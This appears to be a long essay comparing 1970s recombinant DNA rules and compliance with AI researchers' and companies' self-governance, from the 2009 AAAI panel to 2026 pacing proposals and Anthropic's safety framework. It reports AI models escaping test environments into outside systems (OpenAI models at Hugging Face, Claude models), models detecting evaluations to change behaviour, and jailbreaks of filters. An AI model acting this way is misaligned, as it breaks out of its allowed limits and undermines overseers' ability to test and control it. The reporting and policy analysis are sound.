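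The UCSF researchers discovered their mistake around the time of the symposium in Washington, when admitting it would have done their colleagues the most harm. Nobody has shown that this is why they kept it from the public, but the threat of regulation encourages silence most in situations like theirs.

The breach was a real violation of the rules, but it was harmless. The designers of pBR322 had said that it was safe, tests in May supported them, and NIH certified it in July. The replacement that Ullrich used to comply was technically inferior and less safe, so following the rules to the letter did not make the experiment any safer.

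Investigations by the university and NIH ended with "no further action", though the Senate also held hearings. The episode had more serious consequences in 1995, when a federal judge ruled against the University of California in a patent dispute with the drug company Eli Lilly. The judge relied on facts about the cloning that the earlier investigations had missed. The university had appealed when Cook-Deegan wrote. Officials with little wish to punish anyone may not investigate very thoroughly, whereas a company with a patent at stake can pay experts to go through the laboratory's data.

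The next case was at Harvard. Using the Freedom of Information Act, the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, requested NIH's records on Charles Thomas, the scientist who thought the dangers imaginary. NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. Harvard and NIH both investigated and concluded that his laboratory had never broken the rules. He had misled Harvard's safety committee to speed up its approval of his laboratory, but the missing document resulted from confusion for which NIH, Harvard and Thomas shared the blame.

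Even so, Thomas lost access to his recombinant DNA grants for five months during the investigations. NIH took no further action against the UCSF researchers, who had actually broken the rules. A sanction deters people only if they expect it when they break the rules and not when they follow them, so these two cases together were a poor deterrent.

In August 1980 Samuel Ian Kennedy of the University of California, San Diego, acknowledged that he had accidentally cloned the wrong virus, in violation of federal rules. The Michigan Daily's *Scientist responsible for faulty cloning suspended* (1980) reports that someone later stole a bottle of rabies vaccine virus from the laboratory Kennedy shared, and that it was found unopened in a stairwell. The university suspended him for one day, until the laboratory was secure. Kennedy said that an anonymous caller had been telling him for months that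 his work was dangerous and must stop. Early in October *Science News* ran the headline "Gene-Splicer Quits UCSD".

The most serious breach took place in July 1980, when Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. One patient was in Israel and the other in Italy. NIH appointed a committee of its own employees to investigate, and it confirmed that Cline had violated both the Guidelines and the federal rules on human subjects. The second violation was much worse because it concerned the treatment of patients, not just the handling of DNA.

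Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants early. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to certain grant applications. LeRoy Walters calls these penalties rather harsh in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, while Cook-Deegan thinks they were fair. Cook-Deegan adds that more than fifteen years later, nearly all molecular biologists would have recognised Cline's name. This notoriety was probably the penalty that hurt Cline most if he had been hoping for fame as a pioneer.

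Only Cline's breach was deliberate from the start. The compliance condition explains deliberate breaches fairly well, since being the first to treat a patient with recombinant DNA would have been an enormous gain. It is much less useful for explaining accidental ones. Ullrich did not know that NIH had yet to certify a plasmid, and a written notice might have prevented his mistake where higher penalties would not.

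### How good was compliance?

Cook-Deegan counts only two known violations of the Guidelines, in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and omits the one in San Diego, which newspapers reported. If a careful writer can miss a publicized breach, other lists of known cases may also be incomplete. Presumably some breaches never reached the newspapers.

How far the known breaches understate the total depends on the chance of detection. Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers ran 1,000 projects under the rules and that three breaches are known. If one breach in ten came to light, there were about 30, and about 97 per cent of the projects complied. If only one in a hundred came to light, there were about 300, and about 70 per cent complied.

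The first figure seems closer to the truth. Most of this research was academic, and academics want to publish. Their papers describe which plasmids and bacteria they used, and rivals read them closely. But a breach of the everyday rules, such as sucking liquid into a pipette by mouth or leaving a door open, would not appear in a paper, and few people outside the laboratory would hear of it. Compliance was therefore probably very high for the rules about which experiments to do, but is largely unknown for the rules about how to do them.

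The evidence about companies is even weaker. Grace concludes that they apparently always followed the Guidelines, and did so more rigorously than most universities, because they had strong incentives and more money to spend on safety. Companies did have strong incentives, but there were far fewer ways to discover a breach at a company than at a university, so no one could know that companies always complied. All three documented breaches were at universities, which publish their results and whose dealings with NIH are open to records requests.

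High compliance can also mean that the rule covers too little. For most of the 23 years before 1997, the US government did not fund research on in vitro fertilisation. Cook-Deegan found that scientists largely respected the funding ban, with one possible exception. But the research continued in private clinics, which paid for it with patients' fees and other private money, and the government lost its most direct means of influencing how they did it.

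NIH also relaxed the recombinant DNA rules soon enough that few laboratories had to give up anything very valuable for more than a few years. Cook-Deegan suspects that scientists would have broken the rules more often if NIH had made them more burdensome or less flexible, or if the science behind them had come to look doubtful.

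## What AI researchers have drafted for themselves

Biologists in the 1970s accepted a pause and then a set of rules, and gave up some research under each. AI researchers have written principles, codes and public appeals, and have met twice at Asilomar to discuss them, but few of these documents have required anyone to give up something valuable. Concern within the field has grown considerably, though. In 2009 leading AI researchers thought the public worried too much about AI, and by 2026 the heads of several large AI companies were calling for slower development.

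### The AAAI panel of 2008 to 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, most of them prominent computer scientists. They talked by email and telephone for several months, then met at Asilomar in late February 2009. Three groups shared the work:

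- **Pace, concerns and control:** popular hopes and fears about where AI research would eventually lead, including the fear of losing control of machines.
- **Shorter-term challenges:** privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and the use of AI by criminals or hostile governments.
- **Ethical and legal issues:** who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, for example in choosing a medical treatment or a military target, and how people respond to machines that seem to have feelings.

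In its terms of reference, AAAI asked the panel to consider whether guidelines for research would be worthwhile. Horvitz and Selman's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), offered research advice but no guidelines. They had hoped to match the clarity of the biologists' 1975 statement, but didn't think their field was in the same position. The biologists had needed to decide how to end a pause in very fast-moving research, whereas AI researchers hadn't paused any work and many found their progress a little disappointing.

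The panel was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and of people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. It suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were. But some members also wanted research to better define an intelligence explosion and estimate its likelihood. These two recommendations are hard to reconcile. If nobody had yet done the research needed to estimate the likelihood, the panel's confidence that it was low probably came mostly from how slowly the field was moving.

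That confidence looks misplaced in late 2026. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He calls this recursive self-improvement and says it is starting across the industry. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had said "We are not there yet" in a statement quoted by Scientific American, but added that the process could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. The process that the panel doubted has begun, though an explosion may still not follow.

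People have also lost control of AI systems, so far with limited damage. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were looking for the answers to their test.

The panel's advice on nearer problems has held up much better. The panel recommended research on verifying what complex systems will do and on getting machines to explain their reasoning. It also warned that someone might build malicious software that learns about its victims and acts in secret, though its members knew of no such case at the time.

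In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that the panel saw no great urgency, and that the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. In 1973 and 1974, by contrast, the biologists closest to the work raised the alarm. A field can hardly write precautions against a danger that most of its members dismiss. Selman adds that within five years a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, largely because machine perception had begun to work. By then Horvitz had also turned the panel into a much longer project, and *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes the panel as its root.

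### The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation founded in 2014, held the next Asilomar meeting on AI in January 2017. Unlike the previous one, it produced a list of principles. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers first collected opinions on how to manage AI from existing reports and condensed them into a list. They surveyed the participants before the meeting and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups criticised the principles, added new ones and sometimes wrote competing versions. The organisers then asked all the participants which versions they supported, and each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90 per cent.

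This was much more careful than the show of hands in 1975, and it let people disagree in private. But a 90 per cent threshold favours wording that few people object to. (The 2025 biotechnology summit, with a threshold of 10 per cent, had the opposite problem.) Two signatories interpreted one principle, which advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, very differently. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with it but was bothered by what he took to be a hint that superhuman AI was coming very soon, which he thought a distraction from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took it as support for assuming that AI will become as capable as possible.

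The principles state several kinds of duty. Some cover researchers' conduct, such as cooperating so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Many describe what AI systems should be like. Others set goals for society as a whole that no laboratory could achieve alone, such as sharing prosperity widely and avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The principle about upper limits concerns only what people should assume.

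In 1975 a visitor could check whether a biologist who was putting random pieces of monkey DNA into bacteria had a safety cabinet and the right strain. It is much harder to say what a visitor to an AI laboratory should look for:

- **Value alignment:** Developers should design highly autonomous systems so that their goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values". Nobody had an agreed way to give that assurance in 2017, and the principle does not say whose values count. A company whose system misbehaved could reply that it had designed the system to be aligned.
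- **Recursive self-improvement:** Systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves must be under strict safety and control measures. This was a far-sighted thing to include, but the principle names no measures. Anyone who wanted to apply it in 2026 would have had to start from nothing.
- **Failure transparency:** If a system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why. This is the easiest of the three to test, because each accident gives investigators a chance to try. But they can only discover a breach after the harm.

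The 1975 organisers avoided the same trouble by going beyond their general principle that precautions should match the risk. They described four levels of containment with typical experiments for each, and NIH then wrote the details. No one did this for the 23 principles as a whole, although some AI companies later defined safety levels for their own models.

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object that the privacy principle gives people rights over the data they generate but not over data that others collect about them. They also think the meeting set an agenda that suited its organisers, who worried about the distant future, and the industry, which would prefer to govern itself. The complaint about the distant future looks weaker now that companies report the beginnings of recursive self-improvement. The complaint about who was invited is as strong as it was against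 the biologists, and probably stronger, because AI developers had more money at stake.

The institute soon found the principles insufficient. In its 2023 letter asking for a pause, it quoted the principle that advanced AI needs planning and management "with commensurate care and resources", and said that this was not happening. It could not prove that the field had disregarded the principle, because the text did not specify how much care was enough.

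### Ethics codes and conference rules

Many other groups were writing principles at the same time. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, cites an analysis of 36 prominent AI documents, of which two were from 2014 and 16 from 2018. Another review found 84 sets of guidelines, which mostly agreed on broad values such as transparency and fairness. None came from Africa or South America. Green argues that agreement on such broad values can hinder discussion of what they require when they conflict.

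Computing also has older professional codes, including one from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society for computer scientists. Green notes that the ACM can do little to a member who breaks its code. In the compliance condition, *S* is therefore close to zero, so the code can only work by changing what people want to do.

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short stories, each posing an ethical choice at work. They told one group to consider the ACM code when deciding, while a control group decided without it. The code had no observable effect on the answers.

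The experiment is fairly good evidence that giving people a code does not immediately change their decisions. It had 168 participants, so it could have missed a small effect, and people may respond to a hypothetical scenario differently from how they would act at work with a deadline and a manager. It also could not test whether following a code gradually becomes routine, as following the rules on human subjects did in medical research. Green adds that an individual engineer usually has little power over company strategy, so even a code that changed every engineer's mind might not change the product.

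Conferences have more power than professional societies, because researchers need to publish. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. Authors could write that the question did not apply to their work, and a weak statement alone was not a reason for rejection. The organisers rejected four of the more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds that year. In 2021 they replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors report, among other things, whether they have discussed possible harms. Ashurst and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the 2020 statements and concluded that authors needed better incentives and clearer guidance.

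Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, used a language model to check authors' answers to the NeurIPS checklist. Authors volunteered 234 papers, and over 70 per cent of those surveyed found the help useful. The researchers also found that authors could get better marks by inventing justifications, because the checker assessed whether an answer sounded adequate, not whether it was true.

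A conference also sees the work only when it is finished. Stanford University tried reviewing projects earlier. Researchers who wanted money from one of its AI grant programmes first had to describe the risks their project posed to society and discuss with a faculty panel how they would reduce them. Bernstein and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, report that 58 per cent of the researchers they surveyed felt this had influenced the design of their project. The survey was small and the researchers were judging themselves, so the true effect may be lower. Still, the result is consistent with the history of recombinant DNA, where precautions began at the design stage and the funder could withhold money.

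### Withholding models and data

AI developers have occasionally withheld results, as the physicists did in 1940. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing text, but published only a small version because, it said, people might use the full one to produce fake news, spam or abuse. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer science graduates had built and published a copy of about the same size.

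The staged release required little sacrifice from OpenAI and gave others a few months to study the risk. It could do little more, because OpenAI had described the method and outsiders could rent the computing power cheaply enough. Language models had no small group of gatekeepers like the journal editors Breit's committee relied on.

Removing dangerous material from the training data is another form of withholding. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA from many forms of life, left out some virus data as a precaution, but a user soon undid this safeguard.

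### Calls to slow down

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a pause if the companies would not agree to one. The companies did not pause, according to the guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced a new AI company about four months later.

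The proposed pause failed even though it resembled the successful one of 1974 in several ways. It covered a narrow class of work, it had a date for reconsideration, and only a handful of companies could then have trained a larger model. But Berg and his colleagues asked other scientists to put off experiments that some of Berg's group wanted to do themselves, while the 2023 letter came mostly from people outside the leading laboratories, who would have lost little by a pause. The letter also defined its limit by a model's "power", which had no agreed measure, and outsiders could not see what a company was training.

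Amodei now says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, and that slowing down to study them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This has some merit as a point about experiments, but the letter asked for time to write safety rules, and the biologists of 1975 wrote theirs before they had much data. Amodei also has an interest in holding this view, since his company was training larger models at the time.

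Scientists outside the companies later made more specific proposals. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in October 2023, brought together senior Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. In a statement from Beijing in March 2024, they set out red lines for AI. They wrote that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss. Other red lines covered seeking power, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving developers about any of these abilities. In Venice that September, the participants asked countries to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. They issued another statement in Shanghai in July 2025.

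These red lines are much easier to test than the 2017 principles, though testing them is not always simple. The systems that broke into Hugging Face attacked on their own, but Amodei calls the economic damage minimal. Whether they crossed the line on cyberattacks depends on whether one judges them by what they did or by what they were able to do. Either way, the scientists could not enforce the line because they did not run the companies.

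In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a stronger measure, a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would stay until the work had strong public support and there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable. The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The condition resembles the one the 2015 genome editing summit set and has the same weakness, since neither specifies who decides when there is a consensus.

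On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the next appeal, a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anca Dragan, who had signed the 2017 principles as a young professor, signed this statement as head of AI safety at Google DeepMind.

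The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune that they did not want a pause, only the option of one (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to the statement, as reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. That difficulty is real, and asking for ways to verify a slowdown is a reasonable response to it. But signing required nothing of a company, whereas the biologists who signed the 1974 letter were putting off experiments from that day.

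In early September, a group of state legislators went further in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), asking the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement with each other immediately and to let outsiders verify it.

On 12 September Amodei published a plan with three steps:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
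2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the plan's general direction within nine hours. Altman said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Other company heads disagreed. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted each company to look after its own safety and thought liability already gave it reason to. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, said market forces were enough. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed a deliberate pace but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

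Starting with verification makes sense because the 2023 letter lacked it. The evaluators would resemble the inspection teams at American nuclear plants, except that no licensing regulator would back them. Musk suggested that companies could also test each other's models before release, since competitors have an incentive to keep one another honest. Rivals did help expose the San Francisco cloning breach in 1977, though they may also exaggerate a competitor's faults.

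Nobody has said how slow AI development should be. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training, and Altman said progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be". An evaluator could not tell whether a company had broken Altman's standard, because nobody can observe how fast the company would otherwise have gone. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei compares a limit on self-improvement to the treaties that capped nuclear missiles. Inspectors could check those treaties by counting missiles, but AI has no obvious equivalent to count.

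Critics doubted that the companies meant it. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for government, and said that otherwise the plan was a bid to shape regulation in their own favour. This is a fair challenge to the part of the plan that a company can carry out alone. It is less fair to the rest, because a company that slows down alone takes all the losses and may only hand its lead to a less careful rival. Agreements among competitors may also break antitrust law, so Amodei wants government support for them, though Altman said OpenAI need not wait for an exemption. Amodei accepts that even a coordinated slowdown has a limit, because Chinese projects will overtake American companies if they slow down by more than their lead.

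| Call | What it asked for | Who would have to act | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 letter | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI companies, or governments if they refused | No pause |
| October 2025 statement | A ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Governments | No ban by late 2026 |
| July 2026 employees' appeal | Tools that would make a slowdown possible | The US government, with other countries | Heads of four companies backed a slower pace in September |
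| September 2026 statements | Outside evaluators, then common limits | Companies first, then governments | Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators |

*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies also signed a voluntary White House accord at the end of September. They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The limits on speed have made less progress. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned to principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists these principles under headings that include a speed limit on self-improvement, so such a limit was still something to ask legislators for.

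### How far AI resembles recombinant DNA

In 2015 Grace studied the Asilomar conference partly to learn whether early work on AI safety could succeed. She listed six features that made such work look unpromising and asked how many the conference had shared. She found a clear difference in scientific support. The people who called for the 1974 pause were among the world's best-known molecular biologists, while AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce the risks of AI.

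The people warning about AI now include Nobel laureates, the chief scientists of major companies and several of the executives who decide what to build. Some equally prominent people disagree with them, just as Watson and Lederberg opposed restrictions on recombinant DNA research in 1975.

Grace's list also included acting at least fifteen years before the expected danger, which no longer describes AI either. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. If he is even roughly right, AI researchers have less time than the biologists, who needed almost two years to get from the 1974 letter to the NIH Guidelines. The biologists could take that long because the riskiest experiments had stopped.

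Researchers also get more feedback than they did in 2015. Grace worried about efforts that must succeed on the first attempt, with no feedback along the way on whether they are helping. Current models misbehave often enough for researchers to study how and why, and the break-in at Hugging Face was a warning that did little damage. This feedback helps with failures that start small, but much less if the first serious failure is irreversible.

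Grace thought AI might bring situations with no familiar remedy, such as government by non-humans. A new germ would have been unusual, but doctors already knew about gloves, quarantine and hospitals. Her point still holds because, although computer security offers some tested precautions against AI systems that break into networks, nobody has experience controlling a system more capable than the people in charge of it.

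Other differences matter more now than they seemed to in 2015. Biologists could use a weakened strain of *E. coli* and lose little, because they were studying genes and did not need a hardy bacterium. An AI company sells the capability that makes its models dangerous, so a weakened model is a worse product. AI also has no single funder like NIH that could make a guideline binding on most of the field.

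The evidence has also moved in opposite directions in the two fields. Within about two years of the 1975 conference, specialists had good reasons to think the bacteria were safe, and NIH could loosen its rules. In AI, many of the researchers who saw little urgency in 2009 were more worried five years later, and Amodei, who saw no point in a pause in 2023, wanted to slow down by 2026. Rules for AI may therefore have to become stricter as people learn more, while the models become more profitable, and the biologists' experience doesn't show whether a field would accept that.

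## Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies

AI researchers can agree on principles, but the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier AI companies, decide which models to train and sell. In 2023 governments began asking these companies for safety commitments. The companies made several, and many also published policies for handling dangerous models. These commitments and policies are much more specific than the 2017 Asilomar principles. But the companies could lose money by keeping their commitments, and they can usually rewrite their own policies.

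### Promises to governments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, the commitments were non-binding and applied only to future models better than those already available. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House presented the commitments as something companies could do at once while the government worked on regulation.

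Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, group the commitments under three aims:

- **Safe products:** Companies would have staff and outsiders attack each model to find dangers, such as help with weapons or hacking. They would share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments.
- **Secure systems:** They would protect the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who reported flaws. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model.)
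- **Public trust:** They would mark AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The scope of the commitments widened between the first two rounds. The July text covered only models more powerful than any in the industry, so a company that stayed behind the leader could have kept releasing models without the commitments ever applying. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

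At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further than the Washington commitments. They pledged to publish how they measured the risks of their models and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. The signatories included China's Zhipu AI and Elon Musk's xAI, neither of which had signed in Washington. The 1974 letter from Berg's committee of biologists had also described when work should stop, but it listed specific experiments, while the Seoul pledge let each company decide how much risk was too much.

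The companies were to explain those decisions in safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie safeguards to the dangerous capabilities a model reaches. Anthropic had issued the first one in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months (Anthropic, 2026). The Seoul pledge therefore mostly spread a practice that the leading companies had already begun.

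Amodei thinks responsible practices spread partly because companies compete for staff. When a practice leads recruits to choose Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Practices could spread this way without any threat of regulation, but only if recruits care about them. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to race towards more powerful AI, and that it could set an example from second place. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company behind the leader would still have some influence.

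### From a test to a decision

A framework consists mostly of rules that require the company to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely open until it knew more about the models that would need them.

Its rule on biological and chemical weapons worked like this:

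1. **Threshold:** Anthropic decided in advance which ability would call for stricter safeguards. Roughly, this was the ability to give serious help with such a weapon to someone of modest resources and expertise.
2. **Evaluation:** It tested what its models knew about biology. A model can know a lot of facts and still be little use at a laboratory bench, so Anthropic also supported a long trial of practical laboratory work.
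3. **Safeguard:** A model at the threshold needed ASL-3 protection. This included programs that block dangerous questions and answers, and stronger defences against theft of the weights.
4. **Decision:** In May 2025 Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models.

The evaluations have not established how dangerous the models are. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. In such doubtful cases, Anthropic has adopted the safeguards as a precaution.

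That seems right when a company can afford the safeguards, for the same reason it made sense to start with strict rules for recombinant DNA. But Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and it is hard to persuade them with an unclear test result.

Anthropic (2026) had the same difficulty with a threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling out this level of capability with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, similar to the one it would have had to publish if the model had crossed the threshold.

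### Borrowing from biosafety

Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories, and both kinds of containment that biologists use have rough counterparts in AI. Securing a model's weights is like physical containment, since both keep something dangerous from getting out. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to require several people to approve access to the weights, to grant that access only temporarily, and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

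Filters are closer to biological containment, because they let outsiders use the model in a form that should do less harm. Anthropic planned four layers of safeguards. It would vet customers who needed looser limits, screen questions and answers as they appeared, analyse suspicious conversations more slowly afterwards, and quickly patch any new jailbreak (a trick that gets round the safeguards).

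These layers, like the weakened bacteria and safety cabinets of 1976, help most if they fail independently. A question that gets past the first filter because it looks like ordinary chemistry may well get past the slower one too. People also deliberately try to defeat the filters, and if they succeed, the model still has the dangerous ability.

A biologist in 1976 could determine the right containment level for an experiment before starting it, mainly from the source of the DNA. The source was weak evidence of danger, but it was known without testing. AI thresholds concern the dangerous ability itself, which a developer can measure only after training at least part of the model. Even then, the tests may miss it. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026)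 lists this among the limits of the company's own assessment, along with the chance that its models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

Testing can itself cause an accident. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Developers therefore have to decide how to contain a test before they know its result.

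NIH set containment levels for laboratories across the country, and a committee at each institution checked that researchers followed them. A biologist who could not meet the P3 standard had no power to change it. Anthropic sets its own thresholds, tests its own models, decides what the results mean, and can revise its own standards. In May 2025, the same month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, it amended the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may be unrealistic to expect any company to stop a skilled employee who is determined to steal.

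Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic's public mission, has been able to ask for external review of the company's risk reports. It also approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers. This gives people outside management some say, though the company still writes the thresholds.

How far a company can undo a release depends on who holds the model's weights. If the company runs the model on its own computers, it can withdraw the model or add a filter. If it publishes the weights or a thief copies them, other people can remove the safeguards and nobody can retrieve every copy. Published models therefore resemble organisms meant for release into the environment, which the 1976 scales did not cover. A safety level that relies on filters offers little protection once the weights are public.

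### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues checked how well 16 signatories had kept their promises to the White House. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a mark only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. The researchers did not count leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

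The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest-scoring companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group concerned with AI safety.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent across three questions, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero could mean that a company has poor security or that it doesn't disclose its security measures. Companies have more reason to keep quiet about security than about the other subjects, and only one of the eight commitments included a promise to report to the public. Some signatories also develop few models, so they have few weights to protect.

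The scores also do not show whether signing changed anything. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for dangers and published results before July 2023, and might have continued to do so without signing. AI has no public record like the pollution data that King and Lenox used to test the chemical industry's programme. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show success, and suggest that companies report publicly on their actions after six months.

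The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their safety practices in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got higher than a D for its preparations to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, but a panel of outside experts does the grading.

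Rost compared six ways of governing AI and judged that voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design. Rost included them because they govern the most capable systems in practice. The comparison rests on one person's ratings, and Rost acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of powerful AI on oversight from the effect of badly designed institutions.

Anthropic has also reported its own lapses. When it reviewed the first year of its policy in October 2024, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they could have underestimated its abilities. Another set of tests was not designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic considered the resulting risk minimal. It began to track gaps in its testing and extended the interval between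 evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. This explanation is plausible, but a company that checks its own compliance can also loosen a requirement after failing to meet it.

### The pause in Anthropic's policy

In its first framework, Anthropic made a potentially costly promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic revised the framework several times before and after it dropped this promise.

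| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Conditional rules, safety levels and a pause if safeguards fell behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Evaluations every six months instead of every three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes; two separate thresholds for automating AI research |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders |
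| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general promise to pause; public goals and regular risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | A clearer threshold for AI research; a statement that Anthropic remained free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | New powers over external review for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | A revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, according to Anthropic (2026).

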